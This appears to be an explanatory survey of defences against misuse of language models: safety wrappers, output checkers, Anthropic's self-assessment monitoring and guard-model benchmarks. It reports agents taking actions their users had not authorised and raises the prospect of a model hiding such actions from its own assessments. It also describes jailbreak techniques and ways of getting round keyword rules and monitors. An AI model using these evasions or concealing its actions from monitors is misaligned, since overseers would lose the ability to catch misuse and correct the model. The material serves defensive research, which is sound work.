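Khan and colleagues at Intel also automated improvements to the wrapper. A second model read about failures and proposed one change at a time to the rules or prompts. The system kept a change only if it reduced either harmful answers or wrongful refusals on a set of development prompts without increasing the other.

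The first version of the wrapper, v0, was written by hand, and the first round of changes led to v8. To reduce over-refusal, v8 told the model not to refuse requests on general legal grounds if they fell outside a list of serious harms. But this instruction also led Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to give harmful answers to 5.3% of harmful requests in a fresh set of test prompts, compared with none without the wrapper. Khan and colleagues then wrote a fuller list of harms and limited the permissive wording to requests that triggered no rule. The new version, v12, brought the rate back to 0.0%. It also cut successful prompt injections from 14.0% without the wrapper to 0.0%, but refusals of benign agentic tasks rose from 42.3% to 61.5%.

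The evidence that the wrapper reduces successful injections is stronger than the evidence that it increases refusals of benign prompts. Only a phrase detector had labelled those refusals, and it agreed with a model judge hardly more often than chance. After correcting the judging, Khan and colleagues ran v12 on 290 prompts not used before. Successful injections on Haiku fell from 10.0% to 0.0%, and its overall refusal rate for benign prompts was 28.0% with or without the wrapper. Spotlighting alone matched v12's rate of unsafe responses on Haiku in both rounds, so most of the wrapper had no measurable effect on that rate.

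The same wrapper affected OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex differently. In the earlier round, v12 raised harmful-request success from 0.0% to 3.3%. On the 290 prompts, it lowered the overall unsafe rate from 2.3% to 1.9% and benign refusals from 13.3% to 5.3%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Khan and colleagues then tested six models on 225 attack prompts each:

| Model | Unsafe responses, no wrapper | Spotlighting only | v12 |
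|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 12.9% | 11.6% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.9% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4.0% | 2.7% | 4.9% |

Only the two weakest models improved significantly. With eighteen comparisons, chance alone could produce about one such result, so neither improvement is conclusive by itself. The pattern makes sense, though, because a model with a 4% unsafe rate gave only nine unsafe responses to the 225 prompts. A wrapper could prevent few unsafe responses from such a model and might make some of its many good responses worse.

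The keyword rules contributed little to the improvement. Models were no safer on attacks the rules flagged than on attacks the rules missed, so the gains came from the safety prompt and spotlighting. Simple spelling changes cut the share of attacks flagged from 38.7% to 0.4%. Missing an attack was worse than having no check, because v12 and its successor v21 labelled unflagged requests as showing no sign of harm and instructed the model to complete them. When requests were disguised, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 16% of harmful tool tasks with the v21 wrapper and none without it. For MAI Code 1.1 Flash, the share was 28% with the wrapper and 12% without it.

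The latest version, v22, no longer tells the model that such requests are safe, and it undoes common spelling tricks before applying the rules. The new wording reduced the two models' rates on disguised tasks to 0% and 8%, but it also made all four models in a separate test refuse more benign tool tasks.

For models that already refuse well, Khan and colleagues recommend measuring the unprotected model first, always marking untrusted documents as data (spotlighting), and adding the rest of the wrapper only if the unprotected model's rate of unsafe responses leaves room for improvement. But spotlighting can't replace a full safety prompt for agents. When the researchers tried a shorter prompt for unflagged requests, GPT-5.3-Codex's unsafe responses on the development set rose from two to eight.

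## Checking the answer after the model has written it

A check on the finished answer can read what the model wrote instead of predicting it from the request. Answers are also harder to disguise than requests. An encoded request, or one in a rarely used language, may still get a reply in plain English, and an attacker who wants the reply encoded too has to rely on the model to encode it accurately.

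The scaffold can also keep the jailbreak away from the checker by passing on only the answer. Much of a typical jailbreak consists of instructions to the model, such as to play a character who has no rules or to begin its reply with "Certainly", and the checker doesn't receive these. But some answers are hard to interpret without the question. When an attacker splits a harmful task into parts, for example, each answer may look harmless by itself.

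Reading the request as well as the answer seems to help some checkers but not others. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a classifier that reads both sides of a conversation recognises jailbreak attempts better than the company's earlier system, which read only the model's outputs. But in *Break the Breakout*, Kim, Yuk and Cho (2024) found that a small scoring model rated some safe answers as harmful when it also read the jailbreak prompt, so they gave it only the answers.

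### Holding back or cutting off the text

Chat services usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, but a check meant to stop harmful text before anyone reads it has to delay the display. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and an answer is 600 tokens long. Without a check, the user starts reading almost immediately. If the scaffold holds back the whole answer, the user waits 12 seconds, plus the time the check takes, to see the first word.

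The scaffold can instead check the answer in pieces and cut it off when a check flags a piece. The user will already have read everything released before the flag, unless the scaffold delays the display. Early pieces are also harder to judge, because a harmful answer may open with general background. A separate checker that rereads the answer from the start after every 100 tokens processes 2,100 tokens for a 600-token answer, 3.5 times as many as a single check at the end.

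With either method, the operator pays to generate an answer and then discards it. Checking the request first can avoid this expense. A system can also release the answer immediately and review it afterwards. This doesn't delay the user, but it can't stop a harmful answer from reaching them, so its value depends on what the operator does next.

### LLM Self Defense

The simplest check on an answer is a second call to a model. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) inserted each answer into a template and asked a model whether the text contained harmful content. This second call included the answer but not the earlier conversation, so the user's prompt could not directly influence the verdict.

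The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and the smallest version of Llama 2, an open-weight model with about 7 billion weights. Each model supplied 50 harmful and 50 benign answers. To get the harmful ones, the researchers modified requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful prompts. They presented the requests to GPT-3.5 as hypothetical or fictional, and had Llama 2 continue a sentence that already agreed to help. Each model then judged whether its own answers and the other model's were harmful, once with that question before the answer and once with it after.

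| Checker | Source of the answers | Harmful answers flagged, question first | Harmful answers flagged, question last | Benign answers flagged, question first | Benign answers flagged, question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 96% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 96% | 98% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 38% |

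The position of the question hardly affected detection, since a difference of two percentage points is one answer in 50, but it greatly affected Llama 2's false alarms. Phute and colleagues attribute this to a model becoming overcautious when it is told to look for harm before it reads a text. With the question first, Llama 2 even flagged a reply about how to open a spreadsheet. Putting the question last reduced these false alarms, but Llama 2 still flagged 38% of GPT-3.5's harmless answers, far too many for a public service.

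Phute and colleagues concluded that the check reduces the attack success rate to virtually zero. Their test measures the right quantity because all the harmful items were answers that a model had actually given. Catching 98% of them therefore means preventing 98% of the successful attacks in the test.

But the evidence for such a high rate is thin. Catching 49 answers out of 50 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 90%, and raising no false alarms on 50 benign answers is compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 6%. The researchers also hand-picked explicitly harmful answers from Llama 2, because many of its replies sounded compliant but contained nothing harmful. The hand-picked answers were probably easier to recognise than the average harmful answer. The researchers could not get an automated attack that searches for effective strings of characters to work, and none of the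 attacks they used aimed to deceive the checker as well as the model.

Phute and colleagues also had to sort the verdicts by hand, because Llama 2 sometimes didn't use the required format. An operator can't do that for every answer. The researchers suggested adjusting the model's output probabilities so that it can only write yes or no.

### Criticising and rewriting a flagged answer

Blocking an answer leaves the user with a refusal, even if a safe and useful reply was possible. Self-refinement, the method that Kim and colleagues tested against jailbreaks, tries to produce that reply:

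1. The model answers the prompt in the usual way.
2. A cost model, which is a separate model trained to score how harmful a text is, rates the answer. Answers with a positive score count as harmful and go on to the next step.
3. The scaffold tells the answering model that its reply contains harmful content and asks for a criticism. It supplies the opening words, "The problem with this response is that".
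4. The answering model rewrites its reply using the criticism.
5. The cost model rates the new version. The process repeats until the reply counts as safe or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

Kim and colleagues tried this on Starling-LM-7b-alpha and Zephyr-7b-beta, two small open-weight models that they classed as not safety-aligned. They collected 619 jailbreak prompts and generated 2,623 answers from each model. These were the attack success rates:

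| Defence | Starling | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 79.7% |
| Demonstrations of safe behaviour in the prompt | 55.0% | 63.3% |
| Self-Reminder | 48.8% | 64.4% |
| SmoothLLM | 47.9% | 48.7% |
| One round of self-refinement | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| One round, with the prompt and answer in JSON format | 0.5% | 1.8% |

Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of similar size that had safety training, had a rate of 11.9% with no added defence. By this measure, one round of rewriting made two models without safety training safer than Llama-2-7b-chat.

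The comparison gives the scaffold a large advantage because the same cost model triggers its rewrites and decides whether an attack succeeded. Replacing every flagged answer with a refusal would have brought the attack success rate close to zero by definition. The reminder and SmoothLLM had no access to the cost model's classifications. The cost model classified about 95.6% of texts correctly on a standard test set, so its errors could outnumber the 2% or 5% of attacks that still succeeded. Answers were at most 128 tokens long, so the test missed any harm that would have come later.

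The experiment does support the claim that a rewritten answer can be more useful than a refusal. A reward model trained to score helpfulness gave Starling's safe answers an average of 4.2 after one round of self-refinement and 2.4 with the reminder. The figures for Zephyr were 5.4 and 2.2, and Llama-2-7b-chat scored 2.0. These gaps are large, although the averages cover different sets of answers, since the self-refinement figures include only replies that began as harmful and became safe. Searching for phrases on a list of refusals would have counted 54.6% of Starling's rewritten replies as successful jailbreaks, because so many were neither harmful nor standard refusals.

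Kim and colleagues also found that the original prompt affected how models criticised and rewrote their own answers. When a model had to find the faults itself, it often overlooked the harm, apparently because the answer did what the user had asked. That is why the scaffold states that the answer is harmful. Most of the remaining failures happened during the rewrite. The criticism was correct, but the model followed the jailbreak again, for instance by starting with a phrase the jailbreak specified.

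Putting the prompt and the answer into JSON, a format for structured data, made the model more likely to treat them as material to edit. After ten rounds, the attack success rate against Zephyr was 1.4% without this formatting and 0.1% with it. Most of the benefit came in the first four rounds. The model writes two more texts in each round, but only for flagged answers, so the method adds little computation on average when attacks are rare.

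### Anthropic's self-assessment

Since June 2026, Anthropic has run a self-check in which Claude judges the whole conversation, including any jailbreak. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. After each of Claude's replies, the system appends a short instruction, something like "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude then writes a short assessment that states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. The assessment also includes a priority score for human review and a one-sentence reason.

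Recording refusals separately lets a reviewer tell failed attempts from requests that Claude answered. The failed attempts can matter too, because a user who is refused ten times may succeed on the eleventh try.

The Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网) gives a longer account of the system in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). It adds that users can't see the instruction or the assessment, and that neither becomes part of the conversation Claude reads on later turns.

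Anthropic also trained Claude to do this, so self-assessment isn't purely an add-on. According to 凤凰网, in the first of two stages, a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments of many conversations, which Claude learned to reproduce. The training adjusted Claude's weights only for errors in the assessment, not in the user's messages or Claude's replies, so that Claude did not learn to imitate the harmful content in the examples.

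The second stage used reinforcement learning, which rewarded Claude for a valid format, a correct flag, the right category and subcategory, a correct statement of whether it had refused, and a priority score close to the teacher's. An operator could append a similar instruction when using a model without this training, but could not use Anthropic's detection figures to predict how well it would work.

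### Why the verdict is cheap

Self-assessment saves most of its computation by reusing work that the model has already done. A language model processes text in layers. In each layer it calculates two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. To process a new token, it calculates a third list, the query, compares it with the keys of the tokens so far, and takes a weighted average of their values:

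$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $q$ is the query, $K$ and $V$ contain all the keys and values so far, and $d$ is the length of each key. The softmax function turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the text grows. The server therefore stores them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of recalculating them.

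When Claude finishes a reply, the cache already covers nearly the whole conversation. If the conversation is 10,000 tokens long, the added instruction is 30 tokens and the verdict is 10, Claude has to process about 40 new tokens. A separate checker with different weights can't use the cache, because its keys and values would be different, so it has to read all 10,000 tokens. Computation per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so the separate checker would need to be about 250 times smaller than Claude to use as little computation. For a conversation of 400 tokens, it would need to be only about 11 times smaller.

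These ratios are approximate because Claude still has to compare each new token with the 10,000 stored ones, and writing a verdict token by token uses hardware less efficiently than reading a long text. Even so, the added computation was less than 2% in measurements on real traffic, according to 凤凰网, whereas some separate checkers use nearly a quarter as much computation as the system they protect. According to the same account, the verdict is about 10 tokens long, which is too short to include a one-sentence explanation in ordinary words, so the figure may cover only the coded part.

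Reusing the cache also requires the instruction to come after the conversation, because an instruction at the start would change the keys and values of everything after it. Phute and colleagues got fewer false alarms with the instruction at the end, though they tested much weaker models.

### What the detection figures measure

Zhang and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5's assessments with labels from a more capable model that was prompted to act as a classifier. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that the classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94% of those it ranked as high priority. These figures therefore measure agreement with another model. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless conversation and Claude doesn't, the comparison counts this as a miss by Claude, and it presumably counts a false positive when Claude flags real misuse that the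 classifier overlooked.

Zhang and colleagues also say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not found. A score based on agreement with a classifier can't reflect such discoveries. It could also make Claude look better than it is at recognising harm that both models tend to miss. Such shared gaps are likely because Claude learned to assess conversations from a stronger model's examples, and 凤凰网 lists the teacher's blind spots as a limitation of the method.

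The figures also don't measure the share of harmful answers the check could prevent, because they include conversations in which Claude refused. The 78% would translate directly into a lower attack success rate only if Claude were equally good at flagging the requests it had answered, which are likely to be harder to flag.

Larger models are much better at checking their own answers. In a test of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, again at a false-positive rate of 1%, according to 凤凰网. The 96% is well above Fable 5's 78%, so the two figures probably come from different test sets. The improvement with size supports Zhang and colleagues' argument that the check will improve as Claude does. It also suggests that an operator who runs a small model should have something else check its answers.

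Another experiment tested whether Claude had only memorised the kinds of misuse in its training examples. The researchers trained the model without either the cyberattack examples or the financial fraud examples. Detection of the missing category hardly fell, and remained between 80% and over 90% for fraud. A classifier built around a fixed list of harms would be unlikely to detect a category missing from its training. Recognising unfamiliar kinds of misuse is useful because attackers can invent new schemes faster than a developer can collect examples of them.

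### Reviewing conversations instead of blocking answers

Anthropic uses the assessments for monitoring and review, so a harmful answer reaches the user even if Claude flags it moments later. One reason for not blocking answers is that when the researchers tried using self-assessment to block attacks as they happened, the attack success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网. Stopping 78% of the successful attacks would have cut it to about 17%. Attackers can see that a blocked attempt has failed and vary the wording until one gets through, but they can't see a silent flag.

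Delayed review also lets Anthropic combine evidence from many conversations. Each night, its system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team. This helps distinguish misuse from false alarms. For example, if a harmless account has 100 conversations a day, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, it will average one flag a day but have only about a 0.3% chance of getting five or more. At a detection rate of 78%, an account with 20 harmful conversations in a day would average about 16 flags.

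In practice, false flags aren't independent. A novelist who writes about murder or a network security tester may set off the same false alarm all day. For security testers, Anthropic can state in the assessment instruction which system the customer has permission to test. Claude then stops flagging work on that system but still flags attacks on others. Changing one sentence in a prompt is much easier than retraining a classifier for each customer.

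凤凰网 describes two cases that the monitoring uncovered. One customer that accessed Claude through its programming interface accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic reported the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, the monitoring also uncovered a group that was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to automate romance and investment scams. Account-level review is most useful against sustained activity like this. However, the customer in the first case had already received any answers that Claude did not refuse. Review after the fact offers little protection against someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

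### Context against independence

The obvious objection to self-assessment is that a prompt capable of getting a model to give a harmful answer may also get it to approve of that answer. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a circular dependency. A small moderation model may understand less, but the persona or argument that persuaded the main model has not affected it. The various checks on answers differ in how far they expose the checker to the attacker's words:

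| Check | What the checker reads | How a jailbreak could influence it | What the model must process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh instance, answer only | The answer, quoted in a template | Only through text that the answer repeats | The whole answer |
| Separate classifier, both sides | The conversation, quoted as material to judge | As quoted text | The whole conversation |
| Self-assessment | The conversation it has just taken part in | As instructions already addressed to it | A short instruction and the verdict |

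Self-assessment takes little computation because it reuses the conversation's cache, which is also why it lacks independence. Kim and colleagues made their models less likely to obey a jailbreak by repackaging the conversation as data. Claude can't do this while reusing the cache, because it would have to calculate new keys and values for the repackaged text.

A checker that sees only the answer is harder to deceive than one that sees the whole conversation, but it will raise more false alarms about legitimate work. Suppose a user falsely claims to be testing their own company's network, and the model is misled into writing attack code. If the same model then assesses the conversation, the claim may well mislead it again. A fresh instance that sees only the answer flags the code. But it also flags the same code when the user really is a tester, because it can't tell the two cases apart.

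A self-check is more likely to work against other jailbreaks. Mariaccia and colleagues found that models often answer requests they correctly identify as harmful, so asking directly about safety can elicit a judgement that didn't affect the answer. Asking after the reply should help further, because Chua and colleagues found that signs of harm can reappear while a model writes its answer.

The evidence on the other side is limited too. With the question last, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each missed one of their own harmful answers and none of the other's. This fits the objection, but one missed answer per model proves nothing. Kim and colleagues' models tended to overlook harm in their own replies, but they were small and had no training in this task. Anthropic's blocking test is more worrying, because about two thirds of the attacks that succeeded without the check still succeeded with it. Attackers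 who can keep trying therefore often find prompts that get past both the model and its self-assessment. An independent checker might also fail under repeated attempts, so the test doesn't show which kind of checker would resist them better.

O'Shei recommends using self-assessment for subtle misuse spread over several turns, alongside fixed controls that the model's reasoning can't bypass. Anthropic already combines methods. Zhang and colleagues describe self-assessment as an additional layer, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers that run alongside conversations. These are separate Claude models, prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations. Because they judge the conversation from outside, they are harder for a jailbreak to influence, but they may share some of the main model's mistakes about what is harmful.

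An independent checker matters even more when the model causes the problem. Self-assessment has recorded cases in which Claude, working as an agent, took actions that the user had not authorised. 凤凰网 points out that a future model that deliberately hid such actions in its answers could also leave them out of its assessments. Only a checker with separate access to what the model did could then expose them.

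## General-purpose models against specialised guard models: accuracy, speed and price

An operator who wants a checker separate from the main model can prompt another general-purpose model to classify text or run a guard model trained for the job. A 2025 ranking put the general-purpose models well ahead. A larger comparison in 2026 found no such gap on plainly harmful text, so the choice now depends mostly on delay, price and the attacks the operator expects.

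### The 2025 ranking

Mariaccia and colleagues built a benchmark called BELLS to compare checkers. They tested five safeguards from the market and six general-purpose models, which received only the short prompt asking for a 0 or a 1. Each checker's score combines three rates:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{4}D_{\text{direct}} + \tfrac{1}{4}D_{\text{jailbreak}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - F)$$

Here $D_{\text{direct}}$ is the detection rate on harmful prompts asked directly, $D_{\text{jailbreak}}$ is the rate on harmful prompts inside a jailbreak, and $F$ is the false-positive rate on plain benign prompts. *Metrics Description*, from CeSIA, the Paris research centre that runs the benchmark, explains that false positives carry half the total weight so that a checker can't do well by flagging everything. Such a checker scores 0.5, as does one that flags nothing.

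| Checker | Direct harmful prompts flagged | Jailbreaks flagged | Benign prompts flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Grok 2 | 84.0% | 89.0% | 7.2% | 0.896 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.7% | 82.7% | 11.5% | 0.851 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
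| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

This table swaps the published headings of the first two columns, which appear to be the wrong way round. In a separate table, Lakera Guard's detection rates for direct prompts average 66.5% across eleven categories of harm, but the published table gives exactly that figure under "Adversarial Detection Rate". The other systems fit the same pattern. The scores are unaffected because both rates have equal weight, but anyone quoting either rate from the paper should check which one it is.

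Mariaccia and colleagues called their result the bitter lesson of misuse detection, after the idea in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. The ranking supports this less than it appears to. NeMo, the highest-scoring product, sends each request to GPT-3.5 with a detailed prompt, so it also relies on a general-purpose model. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, which are meant to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections, caught many of the jailbreaks. They scored low because they missed nearly all the direct requests, which they were not built to catch. Mariaccia and colleagues included those requests because a real misuse filter has to handle both kinds.

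Meta's Llama Guard 4 was the only dedicated content filter tested, and only on direct requests. It flagged about 63% of them, compared with 76–87% for the general-purpose models. GPT-4 may also have had a small advantage, because it produced the first draft of the dataset's labels.

In an online post, Mariaccia and colleagues also describe a vote among GPT-4o, Grok 2 and Gemini 2.5. On 100 prompts, voting raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94%, a gain of at most four prompts for three times as many model calls.

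### How the 2026 comparison worked

Mariaccia also worked on the successor, BELLS-O, in which Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems. They measured detection, false positives, delay and cost on four kinds of material:

- **Requests:** 1,100 harmful prompts, 100 in each of 11 categories, and 300 benign ones. In most categories the researchers wrote 30 prompts, took 40 from existing datasets and generated 30 with an uncensored Mistral model.
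- **Answers:** 1,000 harmful and 300 benign answers, all written by the same uncensored model.
- **Jailbreaks:** 6,406 prompts made by applying 13 techniques to 620 harmful and 100 benign requests, 9,069 more from a tool that stacks several techniques together, and two public collections.
- **Prompt injections:** two public collections.

In the first run, the small general model Ministral 3B detected about 97% of harmful requests, far more than any other system. Another model from the same developer, Mistral, had generated some of the requests, so Waibl and colleagues suspected that Ministral was picking up traces of a shared style. They had an unrelated model reword the 380 generated requests. Ministral's detection rate fell to 94%, and no other checker's changed much.

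Every general model received the same one-line classifier prompt, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum, but a single prompt can't suit every model. GPT-5.2 classified 93.9% of the requests correctly with the short prompt, but only 86.1% and 89.8% with two longer ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 74.5% to 84.5% with either longer prompt, so an operator who adjusted the prompt could get better results from it than those in the main comparison.

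### Plainly harmful requests and answers

The best guard models and the best general-purpose models detected 93–96% of the harmful material. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a guard model, detected the most harmful requests (94.9%), and Ministral 3B, a general-purpose model, detected the most harmful answers (96.1%). None of the differences between the leading guard models and the leading general-purpose models was statistically significant.

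The median guard model was about five times faster than the median general-purpose model. Part of this advantage arose because Waibl and colleagues ran many guard models on their own hardware, with no network delay, and called the general-purpose models over the internet. Among systems called over the internet, the guard models were about three times faster. An earlier version of their abstract described guard models as 5–10 times faster and about ten times cheaper. In the revised paper, they drop the claim about price and attribute cost mainly to how an operator runs the checker.

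A checker's type is a poor guide to its quality. Among guard models, Llama Guard 4 flagged 70.4% of harmful requests, Google's small ShieldGemma-2B flagged 18.3%, and WildGuard, published in 2024, flagged 92.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, flagged 64.6%. Strong guard models like WildGuard already existed when Mariaccia and colleagues made their ranking, so their 2025 result depended a lot on which products they tested.

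Qwen3Guard's result also depends on how its middle label is counted. It labels text safe, controversial or unsafe, and Waibl and colleagues counted "controversial" as harmful. If they had counted it as benign, Qwen3Guard's detection rate on requests would have been 82.3%. Counting "controversial" as harmful would probably also flag many more of the borderline requests that real users send.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

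For jailbreaks, Waibl and colleagues compared 14 general models with five detectors made specifically for jailbreaks or prompt injections. Lakera Guard, which does both jobs, was the only guard model from the content test that they also ran on jailbreaks, so the results don't show how well Qwen3Guard or WildGuard would handle them.

| Checker | Type | Harmful jailbreaks flagged | Benign requests in a jailbreak flagged | Delay | Cost per million checks |
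|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Detector | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s | free tier |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 s | $1,049 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 88.2% | 14.7% | 2.46 s | $136 |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 86.4% | 12.5% | 0.94 s | $941 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | General | 84.6% | 14.1% | 0.66 s | $97 |
| GPT-5-mini | General | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 s | $105 |
| PIGuard | Detector | 72.7% | 58.5% | 0.21 s | $66 |

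The median false-positive rate was 14.2% for general models and 50.4% for the detectors. General models also had the higher median detection rate on three of the four jailbreak datasets. On the fourth, a public collection of jailbreaks used in practice, the detectors' median was about 92% and the general models' about 73%. The detectors' training data may have included many of the same prompts.

The detectors seem to respond to the form of a jailbreak more than to what it asks for. One technique places a harmful question among harmless questions and answers, so the text looks ordinary. PIGuard and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 caught fewer than 7% of these prompts, while the typical general model caught about 90%. Another technique draws the request in large letters made of keyboard characters. LLM Guard flagged every request in this format, harmful or harmless. The typical general model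 caught about 10% of the harmful ones, presumably because it couldn't read the letters.

A commenter on the post by Mariaccia and colleagues questioned whether false alarms of this kind matter, since ordinary users don't put harmless questions inside jailbreaks. The commenter cared more about detecting very harmful requests that the main model would answer, with a very low false-positive rate on real traffic. This is a fair objection to treating 50.4% as the rate users would experience. PIGuard flagged only 0.3% of the benign prompts in the two prompt-injection collections, but Lakera Guard flagged 14.4% of the same prompts and 20.3% of the plain benign requests in the content test. Lakera Guard's false alarms would therefore affect ordinary users.

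The detectors caught more prompt injections than the general models did. PIGuard caught 92.1% and Lakera Guard 95.6%, while the best general model caught 69.2%. But the general models had been prompted to judge harm, and many of the injections in one collection tried to make a model do something fairly innocuous. A general model that correctly called such an instruction harmless was still counted as missing it. On the other collection, GPT-5.2 caught 96.0%. Prompting the general models to look for injected instructions might close much of the gap.

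The most expensive closed models cost 10 to 100 times as much as the specialised detectors, but smaller closed models can be much cheaper. GPT-5-mini cost about 1.6 times as much as PIGuard, and it caught more jailbreaks with far fewer false alarms.

### Does general capability decide detection?

Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of related models, each with a smaller or older model and a larger or newer one. If general capability determines how well a model detects misuse, the second model in each pair should catch more jailbreaks. The table gives the change from the first model to the second, in percentage points.

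| Pair | Harmful jailbreaks flagged | Benign requests in a jailbreak flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | +2.0 | −11.0 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | −4.1 | −3.4 |
| GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini | −7.0 | −10.5 |
| Ministral 3B to 14B | −6.3 | −19.6 |
| Ministral 14B to Mistral Large 3 | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b to 120b | +18.5 | +3.6 |

In five of the six pairs, the larger or newer model raised fewer false alarms, but in three of those five it also missed more jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues conclude that greater capability mainly reduces false alarms and doesn't reduce misses.

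Another possibility is that some of the newer models are less likely to label any prompt harmful, which lowers both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. The change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 fits this pattern. Ministral 14B's detection rate fell by 6 points, but its false-positive rate fell by nearly 20, so it probably distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones better. Knowing for sure would require comparing detection rates at the same false-positive rate, which isn't possible when a model outputs only a 0 or a 1.

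A model's label also depends on what it counts as harmful. CeSIA's *Frequently Asked Questions* accepts that the 2025 results may reflect developers' safety policies as well as models' ability to detect misuse. The 2026 data support this. GPT-5.2 flagged 66.6% of the requests about self-harm but 95.2% of the harmful answers about it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 38.2% and 89.0%. Both models could evidently recognise dangerous advice about self-harm. They may have treated many of the questions as coming from someone who needed help, which is reasonable for a chatbot but lowers its score as a checker. Greater capability also can't explain Claude Sonnet 4.6's ten-point improvement with a longer prompt, because the model was the same.

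Capability does seem to help guard models. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models on the prompts, reasoning and answers of reasoning models, and found that larger versions of the same guard model consistently detected more. Guard models trained from Alibaba's Qwen models also generally did better than those of similar size trained from Llama, Mistral or Gemma. But the gain from size was small in BELLS-O, where Qwen3Guard flagged 94.9% of harmful requests with 8 billion weights and 92.7% with 0.6 billion.

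Specialised training can matter more than size when the task is narrow. *Fence* (2026) describes small guard models trained on synthetic examples to catch prompt injections and off-topic requests in particular financial applications. They were cheaper and more accurate than larger language models used as checkers. An operator who uses a published guard model on a different task may not get the same result. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested six guard models without retraining them and concluded that they are unreliable across tasks.

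Mo, Wen and colleagues (*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, 2026) also consider it unclear whether current guard models work outside the narrow settings in which researchers test them. They labelled 32,460 examples in 15 categories of harm and built a system that identifies the type of threat, then sends the conversation to a guard model specialised in it. The system detected specific threats better than strong existing guard models and generalised better to unfamiliar data.

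General capability seems to matter most when a checker has to work out what an unfamiliar or disguised request means. When the harm is obvious and its definition is stable, a small model with suitable training can do as well as a much larger one.

### The bill for one million checks

At Waibl and colleagues' prices, the leading checkers on plain content cost the following. "Batched" means the checker processes many items at once.

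| Checker | What it reads | Delay per check | Benign items flagged | One million checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | Request | 0.43 s | 1.7% | $29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Request | 0.72 s | 0.3% | $64 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Request | 0.19 s | 0.0% | $129, or $4 batched |
| Ministral 3B | Answer | 0.44 s | 6.9% | $14 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Answer | 0.13 s | 0.0% | $86, or $11 batched |
| gpt-oss-120b | Answer | 0.76 s | 0.2% | $107 |
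| PolyGuard-Qwen | Answer | 0.37 s | 0.3% | $243, or $3 batched |
| GPT-5.2 | Answer | 1.12 s | 0.0% | $950 |

The prices for Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard-Qwen are the cost of renting a processor while the checks run. A million request checks with Qwen3Guard take about 54 hours if run one at a time on a processor that rents for $2.39 an hour. They take under three hours if run in batches of 512 on a slower processor that rents for $1.50 an hour.

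An operator can't get both the $4 price and the 0.19-second delay, because each request in a batch has to wait for the whole batch. At the measured speed, 512 requests take about five seconds. Smaller batches would give a delay and a price in between.

These figures also assume that the processor is never idle. Renting the cheaper processor for a 30-day month costs $1,080, no matter how few requests arrive. At $29 per million requests, Ministral 3B is cheaper for request checks until the service handles about 37 million a month. Its false alarms could outweigh that saving, since it wrongly flags 1.7% of benign requests, or 17,000 per million.

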